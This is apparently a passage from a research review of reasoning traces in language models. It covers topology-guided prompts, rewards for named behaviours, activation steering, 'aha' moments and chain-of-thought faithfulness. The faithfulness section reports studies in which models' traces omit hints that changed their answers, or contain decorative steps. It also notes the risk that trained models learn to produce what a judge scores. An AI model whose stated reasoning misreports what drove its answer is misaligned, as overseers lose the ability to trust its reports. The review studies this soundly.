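The order of elements may also matter. In the typical topologies for algorithmic and diagnosis-solution problems, models start with forward chaining (reasoning from known facts towards the goal) and then move to sequential organization. Forward chaining comes first in 36% of algorithmic traces and 45% of diagnosis traces, more often than any other element. The topologies most associated with success start with selective attention, which picks out the relevant details. Kargupta and colleagues conclude that models often start solving a problem before they have represented it properly. They compare this with research on human expertise, in which experts represent a problem by its underlying principles while novices work from surface features.

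However, the successful topology does not directly show how successful traces begin. Its starting element only has to come first in some successful traces and have the strongest association with success. Selective attention could meet both conditions even if it usually appeared in the middle. A more direct test would be to compare, within each model, the accuracy of traces that start with selective attention and those that start with forward chaining.

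The pattern also varies with the type of problem. On the shared story problems, the successful reasoning structures of both people and models start with forward chaining. This makes sense if the solver can easily find the relevant numbers and begin calculating.

On the shared case analyses, the typical topologies of both groups start with logical coherence, while the successful ones have selective attention first or second. The typical topologies also contain selective attention, and in each group the typical and successful topologies share six of their seven elements. The successful model topology lists compositionality first and selective attention second, but the edge between them is PARALLEL, so neither clearly comes before the other.

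## What happens when a behaviour is deliberately elicited

Selective attention may come early in successful topologies because it helps, or because stronger models happen to write that way. Telling a model to use it tests more directly whether it helps. Kargupta and colleagues told models to follow whole topologies and concluded that capable models have the elements that predict success but do not use them spontaneously. Other researchers have trained or steered models and then counted behaviours in the resulting traces, so their aims can be compared with what their models display.

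### Ability and spontaneous use

A model whose traces never work backwards from the goal may be unable to do so, or may do so only when asked. It probably needs training if it is unable, but a better prompt might be enough if it only needs to be asked.

To distinguish whether a model can work backwards from whether it usually does, researchers can give it the same problems with and without a request to work backwards. Suppose it does so in 5% of its traces without the request and 70% with it, and that most of the backward steps are valid. The model then had the ability but rarely used it without being asked. If its accuracy stays the same, working backwards more often didn't help on these problems. If the share stays at 5%, the model may be unable to work backwards, or it may have misunderstood the request. Including worked examples in the request would make the test fairer.

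The steps have to be valid because a model asked to verify its answer might just write "let me verify" and repeat what it has already said. Planting an error, as in Essential AI's tests, shows whether the model's check can find one. The comparison also needs a control prompt of equal length that doesn't mention the behaviour, since any long instruction may change how a model answers.

### From topology to prompt

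Kargupta and colleagues call their method test-time reasoning guidance because it changes the prompt, not the model. For each type of problem, they took the seven-element topology most associated with success in the main collection and wrote it as a numbered list of elements and the edges between them. They gave the list to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which turned it into a prompt with a slot for the problem.

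Each prompt divides the reasoning into phases. Elements joined by a PARALLEL edge belong to the same phase, and a NEXT edge leads to the following one. The prompt for dilemmas has three phases:

1. Selective attention, to find the considerations that create the conflict.
2. Compositionality, productivity, sequential organization and strategy selection, to build an account of the dilemma, generate possible responses and choose a way to resolve it.
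3. Adaptive detail management and logical coherence, to examine the decisive details and check that the resolution is consistent.

Claude also wrote a goal and five concrete actions for every element. One action for selective attention is to distinguish considerations that could change the choice from details that are merely emotionally striking. The prompts range from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 for dilemmas.

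The researchers tested the prompts on fifteen models and eleven types of problem, with 50 problems for each combination. In the 2025 version, they also tested design problems, but every model scored 0% on them with guidance, and they left these results out. Since the models differ so much in ability, the most likely cause is a fault in the prompt or the scoring.

### Gains for strong models, losses for weak ones

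In the 2026 version, guidance raised the strongest group of models' accuracy on ill-structured problems by 9.7 percentage points overall and by 18.8 points on dilemmas. If the three ill-structured types count equally, the average gain on the other two, case analysis and design, was only about 5 points. On well-structured problems, the average change across all models was small. It is +1.6 points in the paper's text but +2.6 in its table, and the table's columns support +2.6.

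The weakest group lost 3.6 points overall. The largest losses were 13.1 points for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 9.5 for the smallest model distilled from R1. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that following a multi-phase plan while solving a problem is itself demanding, so weak models lose more from the disruption than they gain from the plan.

The 2025 version reported improvements of "up to 66.7%", which is a different quantity. It is the relative change in accuracy for one model on one type of problem:

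$$\frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy before}} \times 100\%$$

The model was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, tested on diagnosis-solution problems. According to the 2026 version, it solves only 6 of the 84 such problems (7.1%) in the main collection without guidance. If all six were in the sample, a 66.7% improvement would mean ten correct answers instead of six, a gain of 8 percentage points in a sample of 50. In the 2026 version, the same model loses 4.0 points on this type of problem, or two answers out of 50.

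Relative changes can also rank improvements in the wrong order. The 2025 version reported a 60% improvement for Qwen3-14B on dilemmas. If that model started with 25 correct answers out of 50, it finished with 40, a much larger gain in correct answers than the gain reported as 66.7%.

### How the choice of problems could produce the pattern

For the 2025 version, the researchers sampled equal numbers of problems that each model had previously answered correctly and incorrectly, to see whether guidance corrected wrong answers or introduced new errors. But when a model retries the same problems, some answers will change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, even if the guidance has no effect.

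These changes do not generally cancel out. Let $m$ be a model's accuracy on all problems of a type, and $\rho$ the correlation between its results on two separate attempts at the same problems. The sample starts at 50% by design. On a second attempt, the expected accuracy is

$$50\% + (1-\rho)(m - 50\%)$$

If $\rho$ were 0.5, a model that solves 90% of all dilemmas would rise from 50% to 70% on its sample, and a model that solves 20% would fall from 50% to 35%. A prompt with no effect could therefore appear to help strong models and harm weak ones. This calculation is not in the study, and the value of $\rho$ is invented, but the pattern is much like the reported one. Such a prompt would also appear to produce the largest gains on problem types that strong models usually solve, such as dilemmas.

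Two details suggest that this matters. Many of the relative changes in the 2025 version are exact multiples of 4%, as they would be if the baseline were 25 correct answers out of 50 from the earlier run. The 18.8-point gain in the 2026 version also seems too large for a representative sample. Without guidance, the nine most accurate models other than R1 averaged about 84% on dilemmas in the main collection, so they could gain at most about 16 points. Any smaller group from the top of that list averaged at least as much. Unless the scoring changed, the sample must have contained an unusually large share of problems that the models had failed.

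The effect disappears if the baseline comes from a fresh run on the chosen problems. Running every model on the same sample with and without guidance would show how much of the gain comes from the guidance.

### What a control prompt would add

Kargupta and colleagues compared guided answers with unguided ones, but did not test a generic prompt of similar length. Even if all of the gain is real, it can therefore be attributed only to the prompt as a whole, which includes both the topology and up to 35 suggested actions that a capable model wrote for the given type of problem. Advice to identify the affected parties and any irreversible consequences could improve an answer to a dilemma regardless of the order of the elements.

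Three control prompts could isolate the successful topology's contribution. Claude could write two of the same length, one from the typical topology and one from the same seven elements in random order. The third could give 1,200 words of sensible advice on dilemmas without mentioning any element. If the successful topology still produced the largest gain, the case for it would be much stronger.

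Claude wrote both the guidance and the reference answers used to score open problems, which is another reason to want these controls. The guidance may lead models to organise their answers as Claude would, and a judge comparing those answers with the references may then rate them more highly. A control prompt written by Claude would share this advantage, so any remaining difference in scores would be easier to interpret.

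The researchers also report only accuracy and don't count the elements in the guided traces, so it is unclear whether models told to use strategy selection displayed more of it. The conclusion that capable models have these elements but don't use them without guidance depends on that missing count. On the shared case analyses, models already displayed some of the elements in the dilemma prompt very often. For example, sequential organization was clearly present in 81% of their traces, compared with 29% for strategy selection. If dilemmas are similar, guidance could have made only some of the seven elements much more common.

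In the 2025 version, the researchers left open whether guidance draws out an ability or helps a model retrieve reasoning patterns stored from its training data. Testing the prompts on new kinds of dilemma could help distinguish these explanations. For now, the results are reasonable evidence that detailed, type-specific prompts can change accuracy, but only weak evidence about whether models have unused abilities.

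### Teaching by example

Gandhi and colleagues used better controls in their study of four behaviours: verification, subgoal setting, backtracking and backward chaining. They used the same reinforcement learning to train two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play the Countdown number game. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen had displayed some of the four behaviours, while Llama rarely did.

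The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that contained the behaviours and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, so Llama was not simply learning solutions. Llama did not improve in the same way when the examples either had no reasoning or had meaningless filler as long as real reasoning. The filler result rules out length as the explanation, which the experiment on guidance cannot do.

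Another language model labelled the behaviours in the traces. The reward during reinforcement learning depended on solving the game, not on these labels. When the examples contained all four behaviours, the labels showed that reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but made backward chaining and subgoal setting less common. Reporting only the behaviours in the examples would therefore have misdescribed the finished model.

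These results don't fully settle whether Llama originally lacked an ability or just wasn't using it, because fine-tuning can create an ability as well as reveal one. They also come mainly from one game, in which trying a combination, checking the total and going back is an obvious way to play, so the same four behaviours might help much less with a case analysis.

### Rewarding a named behaviour

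A reward can also target a behaviour directly. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) does this for abductive reasoning, inferring the explanation that best fits some observations. In one test problem, Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling happily, and the model must decide whether he wished with a penny or on a shooting star. A model trained only on correct answers chose the star, reasoning that Brad had seen its reflection in the water.

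The researchers gave each attempt the average of three rewards:

$$R = \frac{r_{\text{cor}} + r_{\text{cov}} + r_{\text{dir}}}{3}$$

Here $r_{\text{cor}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the share of the observed details that the reasoning accounts for. $r_{\text{dir}}$ is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it starts from an assumed explanation and works back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it is mixed. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored coverage and direction.

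With this reward, the model can keep learning from a question it already answers correctly. In an early trace on one training question, the model reached the right answer but explained none of three details and reasoned in the wrong direction, so the trace scored 1/3. In a later trace, it explained all three details and reasoned in the right direction, so the trace scored 1.

Salimi and colleagues trained four models of four to eight billion parameters and tested them on eleven tasks that were not in the training data. Average accuracy was 7.4 points higher than for the original models and 2.7 points higher than after training on correctness alone. They analysed traces from one model, which has seven billion parameters and was distilled from R1. The table gives its average accuracy on the eleven tasks and its average trace scores on ten datasets.

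| Measure | Before training | Correctness only | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.8% | 50.6% | 54.1% |
| Evidence coverage (rewarded) | 33.1% | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Evidence-to-explanation direction (rewarded) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Backtracking | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Exploring several explanations | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Eliminating rival explanations | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
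| Considering what is typical | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |

Both rewarded behaviours increased substantially, so the reasoning traces match the intended behaviour well here. Accuracy also rose, but about half of the gain came from training on correctness alone, which made the model slightly less likely to reason in the intended direction. On murder mysteries, the task with the largest gain, training on correctness alone produced 30.0 of the 30.8 points.

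Rewarding either behaviour by itself improved accuracy only slightly. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, adding the coverage reward raised this model's average accuracy by 0.5 points, adding the direction reward raised it by 0.2, and adding both raised it by 3.5. Salimi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two behaviours complement each other. The accuracy results therefore give little reason to credit either behaviour separately.

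As a control, the researchers trained two of the models for correctness on general reasoning problems, with a similar number of examples and the same amount of reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on the eleven tasks fell by 0.8 points in one model and 1.7 in the other. The gains therefore depended on practising abduction rather than on reinforcement learning in general.

The traces were measured less independently, because language models judged the behaviours both during training and afterwards. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be circular. If the judge counts a detail as explained whenever the trace mentions it, training will teach the model to mention details, and a similar judge will then give higher scores for coverage. Human ratings of a sample of traces would show whether the explanations had improved.

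The five measures that were not part of the reward are better evidence of a wider change, but they aren't fully independent. A trace that works through every detail has more chances to compare explanations and express doubt. For the reward, the researchers favoured measures that a model could not easily raise by writing more or hedging, so some of the five they left out may have risen in this way.

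Kargupta and colleagues suggest shaping rewards during training according to which of their elements are present and how those elements are associated with success. A model trained this way would need a different assessor afterwards. If GPT-4.1 scored the elements both during and after training, a higher verification score could mean that the model checks its work more or that it has learned to produce what GPT-4.1 scores as a check.

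### Changing behaviour without naming it

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Steering*, avoided this problem by not rewarding any particular behaviour. They built on earlier findings that base models already contain useful reasoning mechanisms, and that performance can improve when a model uses them at better moments. Their method adjusts the model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights.

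For their main model, Open-Reasoner-7B, a sparse autoencoder summarises the activations at each token in ten numbers, $z$. A small second model, trained only on whether traces ended in correct answers, estimates the probability of success, $R(z)$. If the estimate is low, or the main model was unsure of its previous token, the method moves the ten numbers in the direction that raises the estimate fastest:

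$$z' = z + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla R(z)}{\|\nabla R(z)\|}$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the method can repeat the step several times. It then converts the change back into the model's activations. In a sample of 200 problems, it intervened on about 28% of tokens.

Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, from 79.4% to 83.8% on MATH-500 and from 46% to 60% on a set of inequality problems. On each of two AIME competitions, it rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, which is only three more correct answers out of 30.

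Li and colleagues then had GPT-4o label five behaviours in matched traces from 398 problems, with and without steering. A behaviour counted as present if it appeared at least once. With steering, the share of traces showing course correction rose by 20 percentage points, and the shares showing checks against the problem's constraints and verification of the solution each rose by 10. The steering did not use GPT-4o's labels, so the training signal and the measure were separate. Longer traces do not seem to explain the increase, because traces on the sample of 200 problems averaged 2,595 tokens without steering and 2,596 with it.

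In one example of course correction, nine players each choose chocolate, vanilla or strawberry, with chocolate more popular than vanilla and vanilla more popular than strawberry. Without steering, the model counted only the assignments with a 5–3–1 split and wrongly rejected 6–2–1 and 4–3–2. With steering, it went back to the rejected cases and reached the right answer.

A single example can't show that accuracy usually improved this way. Of the 398 problems, about 69 went from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong. If course correction increased mainly among the 69, it would be a plausible cause of the improvement. If it increased equally in both groups, steering may just have made the model change its answers more often, in either direction. The overall rates are consistent with both explanations.

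In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for solving tasks in mathematics, code, logic puzzles, instruction following and function calling, and penalised long outputs. None of these rewards refers to a cognitive element. The length penalty starts only when an attempt approaches the maximum length, and for a correct attempt it is multiplied by the share of attempts at the same problem that succeeded. A correct attempt that would otherwise lose 0.5 loses the full amount when every attempt succeeds, but only 0.125 when a quarter do. The model can therefore write more on hard problems with a smaller penalty.

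The trained model was more accurate than the original on four benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, and its traces were 30–50% shorter. Length was both part of the training signal and one of the outcomes, but this is less of a problem than it would be for a behaviour that has to be judged, because a program can count tokens exactly.

The shorter traces show that accuracy can rise while a model displays less reasoning overall. Their length is not enough to determine which behaviours became rarer, because the model could have made fewer checks or made the same checks in fewer words.

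## Whether displayed reasoning contributes to the answer

A model can drop part of its trace without losing accuracy if that part never affected its answers. Counting how often a behaviour appears, or finding that it correlates with correct answers, can't show whether it affects the answers.

### Occurrence, association and effect

Here is an invented trace for the clinic problem, in which three nurses each give 14 vaccinations an hour and have 630 to give:

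> The nurses give 14 vaccinations an hour, so they need 630 ÷ 14 = 45 hours. Let me check that. Yes, 45 hours is correct.

The right answer is 15 hours, because the three nurses together give 42 vaccinations an hour. A keyword count would find a check in this trace, and a lenient judge might too, but the model doesn't recalculate anything or return to the question. Repeating the division wouldn't have helped, because the model misread the problem.

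An annotator can find a check in a reasoning trace even if the check did not affect the answer. Checks can also be correlated with correct answers without contributing to them. If a model writes "let me check" mainly on easy problems, it will be right more often when it writes the phrase, even if the phrase is only a habit. A check affects the answer only if the model would have answered differently had the check been missing or come out differently.

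A helpful behaviour can even be correlated with wrong answers. Suppose a model backtracks only when it gets stuck, and backtracking raises its success rate on those problems from 10% to 30%. If it solves 80% of the other problems, traces with backtracking will end in a correct answer far less often than the rest, even though backtracking tripled the success rate on those problems.

### Correct and incorrect traces

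Kargupta and colleagues compared correct and incorrect traces on the 30 problems that both people and models solved. Their averages imply that about 80% of the model traces and 38% of the human ones ended in a correct answer. The table gives length-corrected presence scores for some elements.

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
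| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Selective attention | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Abstraction | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Logical coherence is 0.79 lower in people's incorrect traces than in their correct ones, but only 0.18 lower in models'. People also spend more of the transcript on meta-cognitive controls when they fail (25%) than when they succeed (17%), mostly because they show more self-awareness, with some remarking that they are not good at this type of problem. That share does not differ significantly between models' correct and incorrect traces, so readers get less warning that a model's answer is wrong.

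Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models may produce locally consistent text by default, even when the reasoning behind it has failed. In the clinic trace, for example, each sentence follows from the one before and none contradicts another, so a coder would have little reason to mark it down for coherence. The error is in the first premise, and a fluent argument reads much the same whether or not its premise is true.

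Part of the difference between people and models may arise simply because model scores are close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for correct traces to score higher than incorrect ones. Some people may also have given up early, and an abandoned attempt can score low for coherence even if its reasoning has no errors.

Verification is a much better sign of success in models, with an average score of 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones. But models verify more on story problems than on case analyses, so the gap partly depends on which problems they fail. Suppose their verification score is 1.2 on story problems and 0.4 on the other two types, whether or not the answer is right. This fits the reported average of 0.67. If models solve 95% of story problems and 72.5% of the others, the average score is

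$$\frac{0.95 \times 1.2 + 2 \times 0.725 \times 0.4}{0.95 + 2 \times 0.725} \approx 0.72$$

in correct traces and

$$\frac{0.05 \times 1.2 + 2 \times 0.275 \times 0.4}{0.05 + 2 \times 0.275} \approx 0.47$$

in incorrect ones. With these invented accuracies, verification has no effect at all, yet the gap is 0.25, more than two-fifths of the reported 0.58.

Stronger models may also happen to verify more. Success could lead to verification rather than the other way round, because a model that never reaches a clear result has nothing to check. Comparing several attempts by one model at the same problem would remove the differences between models and between problems, but the study has only one trace per model for each of the 30 problems.

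### How often reflection changes an answer

DeepSeek's report on R1-Zero drew attention to "aha moments", in which a model interrupts itself with a phrase such as "wait" and rethinks its approach. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such moments improve accuracy. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with the same kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used, and collected over a million traces from successive checkpoints. The tasks were maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a change of strategy.

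Their definition of an "aha" moment applies to one problem at one checkpoint. Let $P_i$ be the model's accuracy on the problem at checkpoint $i$, and $s_i$ the share of its attempts that contain a change of strategy. Checkpoint $k$ qualifies if

$$P_i < \delta_1 \ \text{ and } \ s_i < \delta_2 \ \text{ for every } i < k, \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_k^{\text{shift}} - P_k > \delta_3$$

where $P_k^{\text{shift}}$ is the accuracy of the attempts that change strategy. The model must have kept failing the problem, must rarely have changed strategy on it before, and must now do better when it changes strategy than it does overall. The researchers sampled eight attempts at a time. With $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ both at 2/8, at most one in eight earlier attempts may have been right and at most one in eight may have changed strategy.

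Changes of strategy appeared in 6.31% of traces, and only 1.79% of samples met the formal definition. These figures are low partly because the method relies on explicit cues in the text and doesn't count a phrase like "let me check" unless the model then does something different.

On maths problems, the smallest model's traces with a change of strategy were right 14.4% of the time, and its other traces 32.7%. Models change strategy more on problems they find hard, and when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro controlled for the problem and the sampling temperature, this gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. On crosswords, traces with a change of strategy were right more often than others (20.1% against 9.6%), but the difference was not statistically significant with the same controls. Pooled across tasks, the figures were 2.57% with a change and 16.44% without, but this comparison is misleading because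 about 83% of the traces with a change came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved.

Even the remaining 8 points don't show that changing strategy does harm. Two attempts at the same problem can differ from the first line onward, and the model has more reason to change strategy in the one that is going wrong.

An intervention gives better evidence about the effect. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro let the model answer, then queried it again and told it to reconsider. Accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers going from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Accuracy on crosswords and Rush Hour hardly changed. Prompting a model to reconsider can therefore help, even though spontaneous changes of strategy are associated with failure. In a follow-up, the researchers tried three wordings of the instruction, but all asked the model to reconsider. A neutral prompt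 would show how much of the gain comes from answering a second time.

Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often double-check an answer after reaching it, but mostly by repeating their earlier reasoning. R1 corrected only five wrong answers by double-checking, all by fixing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Most of this reflection is self-monitoring, in which a model reviews its work without looking for the cause of any errors. In one of the rarer, more useful cases, a model noticed that part of a triangle supposedly had an area of 288 while the whole triangle's area was 81. It traced the error to coordinates it had taken from code meant only to draw the figure, and started again.

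Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer and gave the model instructions and examples for finding the cause of an error, considering alternatives and adjusting its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't isolate the contribution of each kind of reflection. The choice of cases also favours the intervention, because the models had already failed once on every case and had no right answers to lose. They might have corrected some of the 43 on an ordinary second attempt, and continuing the same traces without the instructions would show how many. Including right answers would show how many the instructions cause the models to change to wrong ones.

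### Better ideas that models abandon

Comparing final answers misses cases in which a model finds a better idea and then drops it. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in traces from eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 400 rebus puzzles. A rebus represents a word or phrase as a picture, as when the word "stand" printed above the letter I means "I understand". The researchers scored each stage of a trace by whether the preferred answer was right, how much of the necessary evidence the model had found, and whether the answer fitted the evidence.

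Depending on the model, 7.7% to 60.2% of the better stages it reached did not carry over into its later reasoning. Doubao 2.1 Pro had the highest rate, with 653 of 1,084 not carried over. Even among traces in which the model explicitly detected a conflict, 32.7% to 66.9% contained no effective revision afterwards.

Still, every model's final answers were more accurate than its initial ones, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Revision was useful on balance, though this comparison doesn't show which part of the reasoning produced the gain. It covers only traces with an identifiable initial and final answer. The recorded traces ranged from about 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol to about 19,200 for Kimi K3, so some may be summaries or fragments.

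Guo and colleagues also took points at which two Qwen models favoured a wrong answer despite a conflict. They restarted the models from there, either with the earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a standard note of the evidence and the conflict. Removing the earlier reasoning reduced how often Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer from 56.7% to 25.0% of cases, but increased how often it found the right answer only from 10.0% to 18.3%. The other model showed a similar pattern. The text a model has already written can evidently affect its answer, in this case by making it more likely to keep a wrong one. Removing the text also led to more errors where the model had been right.

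### Evidence that reflection helps on hard problems

Yang and colleagues take a more favourable view of "aha" moments. They compared four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which often interrupt themselves to reflect, with four ordinary instruction-tuned models of similar size. Each model tried 200 puzzles at each level of difficulty. The researchers counted how often its reasoning collapsed, either by mixing languages, repeating the same words until it ran out of space, or repeating the same line of reasoning.

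The distilled models almost never mixed languages or looped through the same reasoning, especially on puzzles at levels 3 to 6. They repeated words more often than the ordinary models on easy puzzles, but gradually did better than them above level 5. Yang and colleagues conclude that "aha" moments help models finish hard problems without getting stuck.

Reflection could plausibly help a model escape a loop, since a model that writes "wait, this isn't working" can then try something else. However, the models compared differ in much more than reflection. The distilled ones were trained on long, completed solutions by R1, and that training could itself have taught them not to loop. A more direct test would be to stop one model from reflecting on hard puzzles and count how often it collapses.

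The finding that R1's double-checks rarely fix an answer doesn't rule out that reflection helps a model reach an answer in the first place by avoiding loops.

### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much individual reasoning steps affect the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the trace there and asked the model for its final answer. They then compared how likely the model was to give its original answer with and without the change.

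They did this once with the preceding steps intact, to find out whether the answer needed the step, and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, to find out whether the step could support the answer by itself. If $N$ and $S$ are the two differences in probability, the step's score is

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|N| + |S|\right)$$

Suppose a check repeats a correct calculation. If the rest of the reasoning is intact, altering the check might lower the probability of the original answer only from 96% to 95%. But if the earlier calculation has been corrupted, an intact check might raise that probability from 10% to 70%. The score averages the two effects, (0.01 + 0.60)/2, or about 0.31, so a redundant check still counts as contributing if the model can use it when the earlier calculation is corrupted.

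Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This supports the scores with a test on whole traces.

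Some decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct self-check, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. Adjusting the model's activations to make it attend more to such checks fixed at most about 51% of these cases. The text was the same before and after the adjustment, so whether a model uses a check depends on more than the check's wording.

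Decorative steps may still be less common than these figures suggest, because the test takes the model's answer immediately after the step, before the model can act on it. A decision to try another method could shape everything that follows and still score close to zero. The test also works best on steps that contain numbers.

### Testing the faithfulness of a trace

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) developed some of the early tests of it on Claude models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them. A model that gives the same answer after losing half its chain probably didn't need that half. If it repeats a planted mistake in its answer, it was relying on the text.

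In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions, such as a remark that points to option C, and selected cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. A faithful trace should mention the hint, but the share of traces that did was often below 20%.

A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other, because hints test whether the trace reports what influenced the model, while planted mistakes test whether the trace influences the answer. A model may use a hint toward option C without mentioning it, write a full argument for C, and then rely on that argument for its answer. Another may solve an easy sum internally and describe its method accurately, but not need the description to reach the answer.

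Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, make this distinction explicit and test only the text's influence on the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For the clinic problem, they might change 14 × 3 = 42 to 14 × 3 = 45. The model could then use 42 without mentioning the mistake, point out the mistake and correct it, or use 45 and answer 14 hours.

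Gemma-2-9B followed the mistake in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems (normal accuracy 86.5%), 22.3% on a general knowledge test (74.8%) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (57.9%). The written reasoning seems to matter more when a task is harder for the model, which fits the view that writing out the reasoning helps mainly on hard problems. In one random sample, human coders put the BIG-Bench Hard figure at 24% instead of 44%, but the order of the three tasks stayed the same.

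A small model distilled from R1 followed the mistake in only 16.8% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking that the model learned in training. However, for this model they altered the written solution that follows the reasoning trace, so it may have relied on the answer it had already reached. They also couldn't reliably separate silent recovery from explicit correction. Depending on its instructions, a model judge counted between 4% and 89% of the continuations that didn't follow the mistake as silent recoveries.

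Altering a step may produce a wrong answer just by confusing the model, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model used the step. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore gives each intervention a known target answer. In the clinic example, an answer of 14 hours is strong evidence that the model used the false 45, while an answer of 20 is not.

Results also depend on the model. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Young found that faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models, and that training method predicted it better than size did.

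The effect of a step's position is less clear. Jia and Mu found that models followed 33.5% of mistakes planted early in the chain and 22.5% of those planted late, but Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tended to have more effect. Their different methods may explain this. If the model continues reasoning after an early mistake, the mistake can spread through later steps, but if the model has to answer at once, an early step is usually too far from the result to matter.

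### Testing one element at a time

None of these tests shows which of the 28 elements a model relies on. Cutting off the second half of a trace removes all of its calculations, checks and changes of plan at once. If the answer changes, any of them could be responsible. If it stays the same, the model may have ignored them all, or they may have included a check that would have changed the answer only if it had found an error.

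Kargupta and colleagues therefore propose testing each element separately, for example by changing the outcome of a verification step and seeing whether the answer changes. They have not yet run this test. For the clinic problem, a researcher could take a trace that correctly reaches 15 hours and ends with the check "15 × 42 = 630, so that works", change the check to "15 × 42 = 620, so something is wrong", and have the model continue from there.

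A model that reworks the problem and arrives at 15 again has responded to the check, even though its answer is the same. The test therefore needs traces with wrong answers as well, where responding to a failed check should make a difference. For each group, the effect of the check's outcome is

$$E = P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{check fails}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{check passes})$$

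Suppose a model abandons wrong answers 60% of the time when a check fails and 15% when it passes, and abandons right answers 20% and 5% of the time. A failed check then raises the rate by 45 percentage points for wrong answers and 15 for right ones. Such a model uses the outcome of its checks and also detects when a failed check is itself mistaken. If both effects were close to zero, the checks would have little influence on whether the model kept its answer, however often they appeared. Another version of the test could insert "something is wrong" without any calculation, to find out whether the model responds to the check or only to the claim that there is an error.

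Some elements would be difficult to test in this way. A sentence can count as both verification and backtracking, so altering it changes both. Logical coherence doesn't depend on any single sentence that could be altered, and adding a contradiction would also add a false statement. Self-awareness is easier to test, since a researcher can replace "I'm not sure I know this" with "I know this well" and see whether the model takes less care.

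Zhao and colleagues sorted decorative steps, those with low scores, by type and found that most were intermediate calculations. But maths traces consist largely of calculations, so this doesn't show that calculations are more often decorative than checks. A useful start would be to label every step with the 28 elements and compare the average score for each element, which would answer that question for maths.

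### What people say while they think

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people who think aloud, because what people say may not reflect how they reason. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon noted that spoken reasoning leaves out well-practised steps, so someone who multiplies 14 by 3 from memory may say only "forty-two".

One response was to code each remark as a particular operation and check it against an independent record of the process, an approach Kargupta and colleagues trace to Newell and Simon (1972) and Russo and colleagues (1989). For example, if a person says they are comparing two prices, a record of their eye movements could show whether they looked at both. Coding the transcript more carefully can't replace this record, because it still doesn't show whether the person did what they said.

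For a model, the independent record could be its activations. Researchers can also edit a model's trace and restart the model from that point as often as they like, which they can't do with a person. A model's written words become part of the input for everything it writes next, whereas a person can usually go on thinking without speaking. A trace can therefore influence an answer even if it poorly describes how the model reached it.

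The same doubt affects the comparison between people's and models' coherence. Coherence drops more in people's failed transcripts than in models', which Kargupta and colleagues explain by saying that human speech follows the underlying thought, so both break down together. But their study has no independent record of what the participants were thinking. Some people with incoherent transcripts may have reasoned clearly and only had trouble talking at the same time.

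## What the mismatches say about evaluation practice

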